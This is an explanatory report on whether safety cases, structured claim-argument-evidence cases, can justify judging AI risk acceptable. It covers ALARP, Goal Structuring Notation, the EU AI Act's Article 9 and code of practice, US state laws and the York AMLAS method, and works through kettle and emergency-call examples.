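# Safety cases as evidence that AI risk is acceptable across the lifecycle

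## What is a safety case, and what is a list of controls?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. In Britain, nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and military aircraft all have safety cases, which independent assessors usually examine and challenge. Laws such as the EU's AI Act now require some AI providers to judge that the risk left in a system, after everything done to reduce it, is acceptable. The question is whether a safety case can justify that judgement. The usual alternative is a list of controls, which are required measures that an assessor checks one by one as present or absent.

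*Assurance case* is a broader term than *safety case*. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineering body, uses it in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) for any reasoned argument that a system "will operate as intended for a defined application in a defined environment". The standard treats a safety case as an assurance case about safety and a security case as one about security. Not everyone uses the terms this way, and *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) criticised the widespread use of competing definitions of "safety case".

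### Hazard, risk and the test of acceptability

Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" (*hazard*, 2013). Boiling water in a kettle is a hazard. Risk combines the probability that harm occurs with the severity of that harm (IEC, 2013). A scald that happens often and heals in a day may carry less risk than a house fire that happens once in ten million uses.

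*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) describes a fixed order of preference for reducing risk in machinery. The designer first removes the hazard or limits it by design, for instance with a weaker motor. The designer then adds protective devices, such as a light barrier that stops the machine when someone reaches in. Last, the manufacturer warns users about the remaining hazards. The risk that remains after these measures is the *residual risk*, and an *acceptance criterion* is the stated test that it must pass, such as a maximum accident rate or a comparison with an older system.

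The British test is instead based on effort. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviewed six British industries and found the same principle in all of them: risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The principle goes back to a 1949 court case over the death of a National Coal Board employee. An operator must keep adding safeguards until the money, time or trouble needed for the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent. The operator may not skip a safeguard merely because this burden is slightly greater than the benefit, but nobody has fixed the ratio that counts as gross.

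Regulators apply this rule to risks between two limits. A system may not run at all if its risk is above the upper limit, and regulators normally ask for nothing more if the risk is below the lower one. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, advises operators to follow good industry practice first and to treat cost-benefit calculations as a supplement to expert judgement. Some critics reject the principle because it implies that some preventable deaths are acceptable. For example, British Rail decided against fitting automatic train protection across its network after calculating that the costs far outweighed the benefits.

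A system with a long service life can pass the ALARP test at first and fail it later, even if its risk hasn't grown, because the test depends on the cost of the next safeguard and someone may invent a cheaper one.

### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case has three parts. The claim is the statement the provider wants others to accept, the evidence is what the provider can point to (test results, analyses, service records), and the argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for British nuclear inspectors, calls for a clear "trail from safety claims through arguments to evidence".

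*The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of evidence in its account of draft British rules for air traffic software. Direct evidence, such as a log showing that a kettle's safety switch tripped in every trial, bears on the claim. Backing evidence, such as the calibration record of the thermometer used in those trials, gives a reader grounds to trust the direct evidence.

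Long arguments in prose are hard to check, so engineers often draw them. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York devised in the early 1990s, is a standard way to do this. It has six main elements:

| Element | Symbol | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim, as a full sentence that could be true or false |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The reasoning that connects a goal to the goals beneath it |
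| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence |
| Context | Rounded box | Information that fixes the scope or meaning of a goal or strategy |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement the author leaves unsupported on purpose |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The author's reason for choosing a goal or strategy |

Two kinds of arrow join the elements. A "supported by" arrow runs from a goal to a strategy, a solution or another goal, or from a strategy to a goal. An "in context of" arrow runs from a goal or strategy to a context, assumption or justification. Loops are not allowed, so no goal can end up supporting itself. An assumption attached to a strategy applies to the whole argument below that strategy, whereas a justification applies only to the element it is attached to.

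Here is a complete, if very small, case for an electric kettle:

1. **Goal 1:** The kettle is acceptably safe for boiling water in a home kitchen.
2. **Strategy 1**, supporting Goal 1: Argue over every hazard on the hazard list.
3. **Context 1**, attached to Strategy 1: The hazard list (electric shock, scalding by steam, fire after boiling dry).
4. **Goal 2**, supporting Strategy 1: The kettle's safeguards make the risk from every listed hazard as low as reasonably practicable.
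5. **Solution 1**, supporting Goal 2: The kettle's test and design review report.

A real case would split Goal 2 into one goal per hazard, each with its own evidence, but the argument would have the same structure. SCSC states that the notation used to draw the argument only documents what an author asserts, and that readers must decide whether to believe it.

### The step that depends on a complete list

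Even a flawless test report would establish only Goal 2, not Goal 1, because Goal 2 covers just the hazards on the list, while Goal 1 is about the kettle as a whole. If a toddler can pull the trailing cord and tip boiling water over herself, and that hazard isn't on the list, the kettle can pass every test and still be dangerous.

In symbols, let H be the set of hazards the kettle actually has and L the set on the list. The evidence shows that safeguards control everything in L. The conclusion needs them to control everything in H, so the inference is valid only if H contains nothing that L lacks. The same gap shows up in the quantities. The kettle's total risk is the risk from listed hazards plus the risk from unlisted ones, and the report bears only on the first term. More tests of the safety switch shrink the uncertainty about that term and leave the other exactly where it was. (Even a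 complete list leaves some arithmetic to do, since many small risks can add up to one that is not small.)

The argument "All identified hazards are controlled, so the system is safe" therefore has an unstated premise. An introductory example from SCSC states it as an assumption, "All credible hazards have been identified", attached to a strategy of arguing from the elimination of all hazards. Adding that assumption to the kettle case as a sixth node closes the logical gap, but the reader must then accept something the designer has not shown. A more careful designer would make it a goal and support it with evidence about who took part in the search for hazards, what methods they used, and what went wrong with earlier kettles. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects something of this kind, a "thorough and systematic process" for finding hazards. Such evidence can show that the search was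 good, but not quite that it missed nothing. For a kettle, the difference hardly matters, because there is a century of accidents to learn from.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in 2006, addressed this problem in a speech to nuclear engineers. Haddon-Cave (2017), *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, lists the claim that "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" among the classic traps, because a reader who turns to the hazard log may find that it doesn't fully support the claim. He also endorsed advice from two York safety engineers, John McDermid and Tim Kelly, to argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe". The weaker claim is easier to defend, but a regulator deciding whether a system may operate still has to consider the whole system, including what the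 list of controls leaves out.

### What a list of controls asks for

A list of controls for the kettle might require a switch that cuts the power when the kettle boils dry, an earthed metal body, a locking lid and a cord below a certain length. The manufacturer shows that each item is there, and the assessor marks it as met or not met. Two competent assessors should reach the same result.

Industrial lists can be far more elaborate. In the standards for safety-related electronics and software that Adler and Klaes examine, engineers first grade the risk from a malfunction to get a "safety integrity level". Tables then list the measures required for that level at each step of software development, with some choice among combinations. The tables give no figure for how effective the software measures have to be, so it is hard to tell whether a new measure for a new kind of software is as good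 as the one it replaces.

A list of controls is based on an argument about a whole class of products. The people who wrote the standard had reasons to believe that products with these measures would be safe enough, but the individual provider never has to state those reasons. Adler and Klaes point out that an auditor can check every document a standard requires while the reason those documents demonstrate safety stays implicit. This does no harm as long as the product resembles the ones the committee had in mind. It becomes a problem when one of the committee's premises no longer holds, such as the premise that safety functions are simple and do not adapt to complicated surroundings.

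A safety case moves that work to the provider, who must choose the measures, explain why they are enough for this system in this setting, and state the assumptions. Penny and colleagues write that even when a provider has built a safe system, the regulator needs explicit evidence that its risks are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Their draft rules for air traffic software use a five-level index, with each higher level requiring deeper and more rigorous evidence. At the higher levels, the provider must add a second, independent argument, because a long chain of reasoning from one source of evidence has more places where the provider could miss something.

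A safety case can reveal more about a system than a list of controls, but it also depends more on who assesses it. Anyone with a ruler can check that a kettle's cord is short enough, but judging whether the three hazards in a safety case are the only ones requires someone who knows kettles and is willing to disagree with the manufacturer. Sujan and colleagues found that many sectors had only poorly defined standards for what makes a safety case convincing, which makes the job harder for regulators who are already short of staff.

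### Goals, prescriptions and the nuclear origin

Safety cases tend to go with goal-setting regulation, and lists of controls with prescriptive regulation. Penny and colleagues illustrate the difference with a cliff. A goal-setting rule requires that people "shall be prevented from falling over the edge of the cliff" and leaves the means open. A prescriptive rule requires a rail one metre high. Anyone can check the rail with a tape measure, but an owner who prefers a hedge under the goal-setting rule has to persuade the regulator that hedges work.

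They make three arguments against prescription. First, if someone falls over a rail that met the rule, whoever wrote the rule gets blamed, although the law makes the owner responsible for safety. Second, prescriptions are based on past experience, which suits innovative industries badly because the innovator knows the new design better than the regulator does. Third, prescriptions fix the good practice of their day, so they may eventually stop a provider from adopting something better. These arguments assume that the provider is willing and able to think hard about its own risks, and a prescriptive rule like the metre-high rail may be safer when it is not.

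*Goals-based and rules-based approaches to regulation*, a British government publication, reports that most regimes combine the two, supplementing goals with guidelines or "safe harbours" (measures that count as compliance if a provider adopts them) and allowing exceptions to rules. A list of controls can also be part of a safety case, as evidence for one of its goals.

Safety cases began in British nuclear licensing. Sujan and colleagues name nuclear power as the first British industry to adopt the approach. A reactor fire at Windscale in 1957 led to a licensing law in 1959, which Parliament revised as the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*. The 1965 Act made it an offence for anyone but the state's Atomic Energy Authority to install or operate a reactor on a site without a licence, and required the minister to attach whatever conditions seemed necessary for safety. Its licensing sections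 do not use the words "safety case". The modern duty to have one comes from the licence conditions, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation now enforces under the Act. Condition 23 requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and condition 15 requires periodic review. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988.

### Learning systems

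These methods were developed for plant, machinery and software that people had designed part by part. A *learning system* gets its behaviour from training on data, not from rules that someone wrote out. Adler and Klaes similarly reserve "AI" for software that is "not explicitly programmed and hard to interpret". Their definition excludes expert systems with readable, hand-written rules, although the draft of the EU's AI Act at the time they wrote included them.

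The distinction matters to a safety case because it affects whether a provider can point to the part of the software that meets a given requirement. The air traffic rules that Penny and colleagues describe call for a provider to trace every safety requirement through the design into the finished software. A provider can trace a requirement to particular lines of code in a conventional program, but only to a large set of numbers in a trained model. Training adjusts these numbers, and no single one corresponds to a requirement such as "stop for pedestrians".

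Some learning systems stop learning before anyone uses them. The provider fixes the model's parameters (the numbers set by training) at release, and customers run the version that testers examined until the provider issues another. Other systems keep adjusting their parameters in use, as a recommendation system does when it updates itself on its users' clicks. The same air traffic rules require all evidence to come from a known version of the software. A frozen model can meet that requirement, but if a model keeps learning, each update makes it less like the tested version, and its provider must also argue that the old test results still apply.

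## What must AI providers show under lifecycle risk duties?

A provider that keeps changing its model has to keep arguing that the old evidence still applies, and European law will soon require this kind of work. The EU's AI Act places a *lifecycle risk duty* on providers of high-risk AI systems, who must identify, reduce and judge risk from design until withdrawal. A code of practice under the Act sets a similar duty for the most advanced *general-purpose models*, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. California, New York and Illinois mainly require developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents. The regimes differ most in whether a provider must conclude that the risk is acceptable and whether it must share its reasons with anyone.

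### Article 9 of the AI Act

A system can count as high-risk if it is used for a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit assessment or education. It can also count as high-risk if it performs a safety function in a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift or a medical device.

The current text of the duty, the European Commission's *Article 9*, describes a continuous process that the provider plans and runs throughout the system's life. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when customers use the system as intended. It estimates and evaluates the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter letting a tool designed to rank applicants reject them without human review. It also evaluates other risks discovered once the system is on the market, and adopts measures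 against the risks it has identified.

After these measures, the residual risk from each hazard must be acceptable, and so must the overall residual risk of the system. A system can meet the first requirement but not the second. Suppose a recruitment tool has five independent faults, each of which wrongly rejects 1 in 200 qualified applicants. The provider accepts up to 1 in 100 from any one fault and up to 1 in 50 overall. Each fault is within its limit, but the share of qualified applicants who get past all five is 0.995⁵, or about 97.5%, so the tool wrongly rejects about 1 in 40 and exceeds the overall limit. These risks are easy to combine because all five faults cause the same harm. Article 9 covers both injuries and violations of rights but provides no common unit for adding them up.

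Providers must choose measures in the same order as machine designers. They must first reduce risk through design "as far as technically feasible", then add controls, and then give customers information and, where appropriate, training. For the recruitment tool, the provider could remove a data field that stands in for ethnicity, then have a person review every rejection, then tell employers which kinds of job it never tested the tool on.

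Testing is the main evidence named in Article 9. Providers must test a system before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. This prevents a provider from setting the threshold just below a result it has already seen, but it doesn't connect the threshold to the risk. A tool may pass a threshold of 95% accuracy, and a regulator will still want to know why errors in the other 5% of cases are acceptable when they affect people looking for work. A safety case would include the answer in its argument. Article 9 requires providers to document the risk management system, but it doesn't expressly require their reasons for judging the risk acceptable.

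The article also affects which hazards a provider lists. "Known and reasonably foreseeable" requires a good search but not a complete one. Paragraph 3 then limits the whole article to risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. Read literally, this excludes a risk that nobody can reduce, even though such a risk may be the best reason to keep a system off the market. The phrase "overall residual risk" suggests that such risks are included, since they remain after mitigation. On the literal reading, a provider could comply while deliberately leaving a known hazard off the list. A safety case for the whole system would have to include that hazard.

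### The new deadlines

Article 9 does not bind providers yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that came into force in July 2026, postponed it. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties for Annex III systems will start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for systems in regulated products will start on 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) explains that the delay was partly meant to ensure that companies have the necessary standards and guidelines before the requirements apply.

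Orrick notes that Annex III systems already on the market by the 2027 date are subject to the requirements only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore buy a recruitment tool in November 2027 and use it for years without anyone having judged its risks under Article 9. For learning systems, whether the requirements apply will depend largely on whether retraining counts as a substantial modification.

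The Omnibus also narrowed how the Act applies to some products. Fewer of the Act's obligations now apply to machinery, which has its own EU regulation. The European Commission can limit the Act's application where a product law already has equivalent requirements for AI. A system counts as a safety component only if its purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger them.

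### Standards and the presumption of conformity

The Act leaves the method of judging risk largely to *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Providers don't have to follow these standards, but if one does, the authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, and anyone who disagrees has to show otherwise. This *presumption of conformity* makes the content of a standard nearly as important as the law, because few companies will want to prove compliance from scratch.

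The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC issued prEN 18228, the draft standard for Article 9, in May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Its table of contents lists separate processes for setting the criteria for residual risk and for overall residual risk, and an annex on the evidence behind the criteria. A provider should therefore have grounds for the risk level it accepts, but one company might accept 1 wrongful rejection in 50 and a competitor only 1 in 500, and both could follow the standard if each supported its choice.

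This flexibility is reasonable because no single number could suit both a lift and a credit score. But the presumption of conformity would then cover how a provider reached its judgement, even though no one outside the company had set the acceptable level of risk. The draft does tell providers to take into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art", meaning accepted good practice rather than the latest research. That helps less with new kinds of systems, which have little accepted practice to draw on.

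Providers must keep the results in a *risk management file*. CEN-CENELEC define this as a set of records and other documents, a definition they took from ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. Such a file may hold everything a safety case needs except the reasoning that connects the documents to the claim. The draft also has a clause called "Completeness of risk control". In ISO 14971, the clause with that title requires manufacturers to check that they have considered the risks from all *identified* hazardous situations. If the AI standard follows this model, a provider could satisfy the clause even if it had failed to identify a serious hazard.

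Danish Standards reports that the consultation on prEN 18228 ran until 30 July 2026. The presumption can apply only once the standards bodies have published a final version and the Commission has harmonised it. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to request unified standards that cover the AI Act and existing product laws.

Often, nobody outside the provider will check its judgement before release. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) noted that the Commission's original proposal made self-certification the default. The final Act keeps it for most Annex III uses. National authorities can still investigate a system later, but the AI Office, part of the Commission, is solely responsible for supervising most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

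### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act has applied separate duties to general-purpose models since August 2025. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers can comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, which includes the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk obligations.

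Measure 4.1 of the chapter covers acceptance criteria. For each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons, the company defines tiers based on what a model can do. A low tier might be explaining textbook biology, and a higher one guiding an amateur through laboratory work. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. The company must describe how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, and justify why using them this way ensures that the risks are acceptable.

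The company must also leave a *safety margin* in case the model becomes more capable after the assessment, the assessment missed abilities the model already had (perhaps because the testers didn't prompt it well enough), or users find ways around the safeguards. If tests put a model just below a dangerous tier, the company can't simply report that the model has not reached it. The code sets no figure for the margin and requires only that it be appropriate to the risk. Under Measure 4.2, the company may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable.

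Measure 7.2 requires the company to give the AI Office a report containing a detailed justification of why the systemic risks are acceptable, the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and an account of how the company decided to proceed. The company must submit the report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those that national security laws require. A company acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must send an interim version with the justification without delay.

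This is close to a safety case. Its claim is that the systemic risks are acceptable, and its argument is the justification. For evidence, the European Commission's chapter calls for all relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and a description of each safeguard's limitations. Safety engineers call the conditions under which the justification would fail *defeaters*, meaning reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step from one to the other. A company might write, for instance, that its justification depends on users having no access to laboratory software. Such a statement, which a list of controls would not include, would let the AI Office know what to watch for.

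However, the chapter does not require the clear trail from claims to evidence that British nuclear inspectors expect. A company could meet Measure 7.2 with a long essay and leave the AI Office to work out which test supports which conclusion. By contrast, UN Regulation 185 on automated driving requires a safety case by name.

### State laws in America and a proposal in Britain

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. These details come from *New York RAISE Act* (2026),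 a report by the news site The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explains that SB 53 responds to two concerns: lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, and may leave the public exposed if they wait. The California law lets companies design their own risk management, has them disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies powers to verify what they say. Because the disclosures are also meant to inform later laws, the regime can succeed even if they show that some risks are too high. Article 9 and the European code, by contrast, require the provider to conclude that the risks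 are acceptable before release.

Published frameworks and audits can still support a claim of acceptable risk, depending on what the auditor examines. The European code distinguishes between a company's *adherence* to its framework and the framework's *adequacy* for the risks. An auditor can check adherence much like a list of controls, by comparing what the company promised with what it did. To assess adequacy, the auditor must judge whether keeping those promises would make the model safe enough, so the company needs to provide an argument that it would.

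Under the 2025 version of another California bill, SB 813, private bodies approved by the state's attorney general would have certified AI models. Developers of certified models would have gained a defence in some injury lawsuits. Certification would have moved much of the judgement about acceptable risk from the developer to the certifier.

Britain has no law on frontier AI safety. *Guardrails for growth*, a report published on 18 November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps and makes recommendations on each. The gaps include the absence of evidence before release that a model is safe, the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims, and the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment. The committee also suggests that developers may need a statutory duty to prevent harm. The AI Security Institute tests models,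 but companies cooperate voluntarily, so it has no guarantee of access before release and no assurance that anyone will act if its assessment differs from the company's.

The first gap on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's list is that nobody has defined acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The demand for evidence before release depends on these definitions, since a developer can't show that a model meets undefined thresholds. The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to make the final decision about which risks society should accept. The European regimes leave much more of that decision to providers.

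### Who may judge a risk acceptable?

Article 9 requires that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable" but does not specify who judges. In practice the provider judges first, and it has a commercial interest in finding the risk acceptable. One way to limit the provider's discretion is to require so much risk reduction that little room for judgement remains. The Commission tried this in its 2021 proposal, which called for providers to reduce risks "as far as possible".

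Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that this test doesn't work, and their main evidence comes from medical devices. In 2010, the Commission objected to an international standard that treated "as far as possible" like the British ALARP principle and so allowed manufacturers to consider costs. The standards body then clarified that manufacturers could not take economic considerations into account in Europe. The organisations that certify devices reported that they no longer knew where manufacturers should stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised clients to keep their economic analysis in a separate document, so anyone reviewing the safety argument can't see the manufacturer's real reason for stopping.

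They preferred the European Parliament's version, under which a risk had to be "reasonably judged" acceptable. Courts have long applied this kind of test in negligence cases, weighing the likelihood and severity of harm against the cost of precautions and their effect on the usefulness of the activity. For example, an electric surgical cutting tool would be safer at very low power, but it would no longer cut. To keep companies from abusing the test, the two scholars would resolve uncertainty in favour of caution. They also suggest ALARP as a compromise, since it already favours caution.

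The final Act adopted only part of this advice. It replaced "as far as possible" with Parliament's "as far as technically feasible", but left out "reasonably" before "judged" and the proposal to involve experts and external stakeholders. The role of cost therefore remains unclear. If a technically feasible safeguard would cost €1 million a year and prevent one wrongful rejection, a strict reader of the Act would require it, but a reader who stresses the article's references to "appropriate" and "targeted" measures might not.

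An obvious objection to a reasonableness test is that engineers have no special authority to decide what risks the public should accept. Fraser and Bello y Villarino take this seriously but point out that a strict rule has the same problem. Someone still has to decide where risk reduction stops, and under "as far as possible" that was usually whoever defined the state of the art. Technical standards bodies consist mostly of industry insiders with little experience of human rights. Leading companies can also change what counts as good practice for commercial reasons. The scholars cite Google's announcement that it would "recalibrate" the risk it accepted to compete with OpenAI. They want affected groups to have a say in the judgement and regulators to guide it.

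Britain's ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") regimes suggest a way to divide the work. A public body makes the political decision about the upper limit on risk, and the company, which knows the system best, makes the engineering decisions below that limit. prEN 18228 sets no such limit, so providers that follow it will have to make both kinds of decision.

### Can harm to fundamental rights be traded off?

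Safety regulators openly weigh the cost of a safeguard against the injuries it would prevent, but the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights sets a different test for limiting a right. The limit must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and be necessary and proportionate to a public interest or to the protection of other people's rights. Saving a developer money is not one of the permitted aims. Some rights, such as the right not to be tortured, allow no exceptions.

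Fraser and Bello y Villarino nevertheless defend weighing, partly because rejecting an AI system can also harm rights. If a lending tool is less biased than the bank staff it would replace, making it too expensive to use leaves applicants with the more biased process. This argument is persuasive when the people who benefit from the system also bear its errors, but weaker when the errors fall on others. For example, the recruitment tool that wrongly rejects 1 in 40 qualified applicants might reject 1 in 10 from a minority that makes up a tenth of them, and 1 in 60 of the rest. The overall rate would still be 1 in 40, yet members of the minority would have grounds to complain of discrimination, however much everyone else benefits. An acceptance criterion for this kind of harm therefore has to include a limit for each group.

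Lawmakers can also ban some uses outright instead of weighing their harms. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report from Britain's Parliament, recommends banning the most dangerous uses and regulating the others according to risk. The AI Act already has this structure, and the Omnibus added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, which have applied since 2 December 2026. These bans still require some judgement. Orrick explains that they cover systems designed to produce such material, and also systems that lack "reasonable, proportionate and effective safeguards" where such output is foreseeable and reproducible. The provider of a general image generator must therefore still be able to argue that its safeguards are good enough.

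For uses that remain legal, prEN 18228 has an annex on fundamental rights, with a section on setting acceptability criteria for "interferences" with them. This implies that a provider can find some interferences acceptable. The annex is informative, meaning it offers guidance but sets no requirements.

### The duties compared

| Duty and start date | What the provider must show | Evidence named | Reviewer |
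|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 (2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products) | The residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk are acceptable | Tests against thresholds set in advance; documentation of the risk management system | Often the provider itself; an independent body in some cases; authorities can investigate later |
| prEN 18228 (draft; voluntary) | Residual risks meet objective criteria that the provider has set | Risk management file | As for Article 9, with a presumption of conformity once the standard is harmonised |
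| EU code of practice, Measures 4.1 and 7.2 (voluntary; before a model goes on the market) | Each systemic risk and the overall systemic risk are acceptable, with a safety margin | Detailed justification, conditions under which it would fail, evaluation results and samples | AI Office |
| California SB 53 (January 2026) | The developer has published a safety framework and reports serious incidents | Framework; incident reports within 15 days | Government bodies |
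| New York RAISE Act (1 January 2027) | The developer has published a safety framework and reports critical incidents | Framework; incident reports within 72 hours | State authorities |
| Illinois SB 315 (start of 2027; audits from 2028) | A large frontier developer has undergone an annual audit | Audit results | Independent auditors |
| UK committee's proposals (not law) | A model is safe enough to release | Safety evidence before release | Independent verifiers, with government deciding which risks are acceptable |

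## How is a claim of acceptable risk argued for a learning system?

Article 9 and the code of practice both require a provider to conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable, but neither explains how to reach that conclusion from test results. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), published by the University of York, sets out a method for systems that learn from data. The method has six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, the provider gathers evidence and completes an argument template drawn in Goal Structuring Notation.

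An invented example is a tool that grades emergency calls, a use that Annex III of the AI Act lists as high-risk. A call centre receives 100,000 calls a year, of which 2,000 concern a life-threatening condition. Software transcribes the first minute of each call, and a trained model grades the call urgent or non-urgent. Urgent calls get an ambulance at once, while non-urgent callers wait for a nurse to ring back. The main hazard is a life-threatening call graded non-urgent. The provider's acceptance criterion is at most 1 such miss per 1,000 life-threatening calls, or 2 a year at this centre. The tool missed none of the 3,000 life-threatening calls in the provider's test set.

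### Scope and safety requirements

AMLAS starts from the whole system because a model's safety depends on how it is used. A wrong grade does little harm if a person listens to every call, but it can kill someone if nobody does. In the scoping stage, the provider describes the system, its operating conditions and the model's role, and decides how much of the system's safety depends on the model. The top claim of the component argument is that, under those operating conditions, the model meets the safety requirements allocated to it. AMLAS explicitly bases this claim on the assumption that the earlier hazard analysis identified the right requirements, which the safety case for the whole system has to justify.

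The miss rate allowed for the tool depends on how many of its misses the human call handlers would catch. If they caught half, the tool could miss 2 life-threatening calls per 1,000 and the centre would still meet its criterion of 1 per 1,000. But Hawkins and colleagues warn about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. If handlers came to rely on the tool and caught only a fifth of its misses, 1.6 per 1,000 would go uncaught. The provider in this example therefore assumes that handlers catch none and holds the tool itself to 1 per 1,000. For systems with many parts, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses fault trees, diagrams of how separate failures combine into an accident, to divide a system-level target among components.

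The next stage turns these requirements into numbers that developers can train and test against. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, do this for a driverless car that must recognise stop signs. They start with an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, which might be judged against a careful and competent human driver. Dividing this by the number of signs a car meets in that distance gives the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. Because the camera films each sign many times, the detector doesn't have to be right in every frame. After allowing for braking distance, they require it to detect a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres.

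Paterson and colleagues then convert this requirement, along with limits on false detections and misplaced signs, into one standard score for object detectors, which must be at least 0.90. This last step needs the most scrutiny because a good result on false detections can offset a poor one on missed signs in a single score. The provider must therefore show that a model scoring 0.90 also meets each of the original limits.

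The call-grading tool needs less conversion because its criterion is already a rate. However, a tool could meet that criterion by grading every call urgent, which would send ambulances to sprained ankles while someone in cardiac arrest waited. Because false alarms are also a hazard, the provider adds a second criterion, under which the tool may grade at most 1 in 5 non-urgent calls as urgent. AMLAS also calls for *robustness* requirements, under which the model must perform well across the conditions it will meet in use. For emergency calls, these might include background noise, accent, line quality and whether the patient or a bystander is speaking.

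Experts then review the requirements, or engineers simulate a system that obeys them, to check that the numbers capture what the original requirements meant. This is difficult when a model takes over a human judgement. A handler who hears "he's gone a funny colour" may send an ambulance without being able to state the rule she applied. Hawkins and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend and what the requirements specify. They think it is very hard to write even a credible set of requirements for open environments, let alone a complete set. In *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Shahbeigi (2025) likewise warn that traditional ways of specifying requirements may not suit machine learning.

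### Data, training and verification

A learned model depends on its training examples, so under AMLAS the provider sets four kinds of requirements for the data. *Relevance* means that the examples match the intended setting, such as calls to this country's emergency number. *Completeness* means that they cover the conditions of use, and *accuracy* means that their labels are right. *Balance* means that each important group has enough examples. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate a lack of balance with a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, where 93.6% of the training data came from male patients although doctors would use the model for women too.

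Complete data must cover many combinations of conditions. The York guidance gives the example of a system recognising 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. For the call-grading tool, ten kinds of emergency, four noise levels, five accents and three types of caller make 600 combinations. The 3,000 test calls would average five per combination, but some rare combinations would have none. AMLAS states that most practical systems can't have complete data. It requires the provider to find the gaps and explain why they don't undermine safety.

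The provider divides the data into three sets. Developers use the first to build the model and the second to compare candidate models. They never see the third, the *verification data*, because a developer who knew which calls the model had failed on could train it to pass those calls without fixing the underlying weakness.

Under the York guidance, people who collect verification data should look for realistic ways to break the model, which means choosing many hard cases. But a failure rate shows how often the tool fails in normal use only if the test calls are typical, which they would not be if half came from people shouting over traffic. The provider in this example therefore draws its 3,000 calls at random from past life-threatening calls and keeps a separate set of hard calls for testing robustness.

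During training, developers keep a log of their choices and reasons. The model in this example gives each call a score, and the developers choose the cut-off above which a call counts as urgent. A lower cut-off produces fewer misses and more false alarms, and the log shows how they settled on a value that met both criteria. This indirect evidence can't show that the model is safe, but it gives a reviewer some reason to believe that a good test result wasn't luck.

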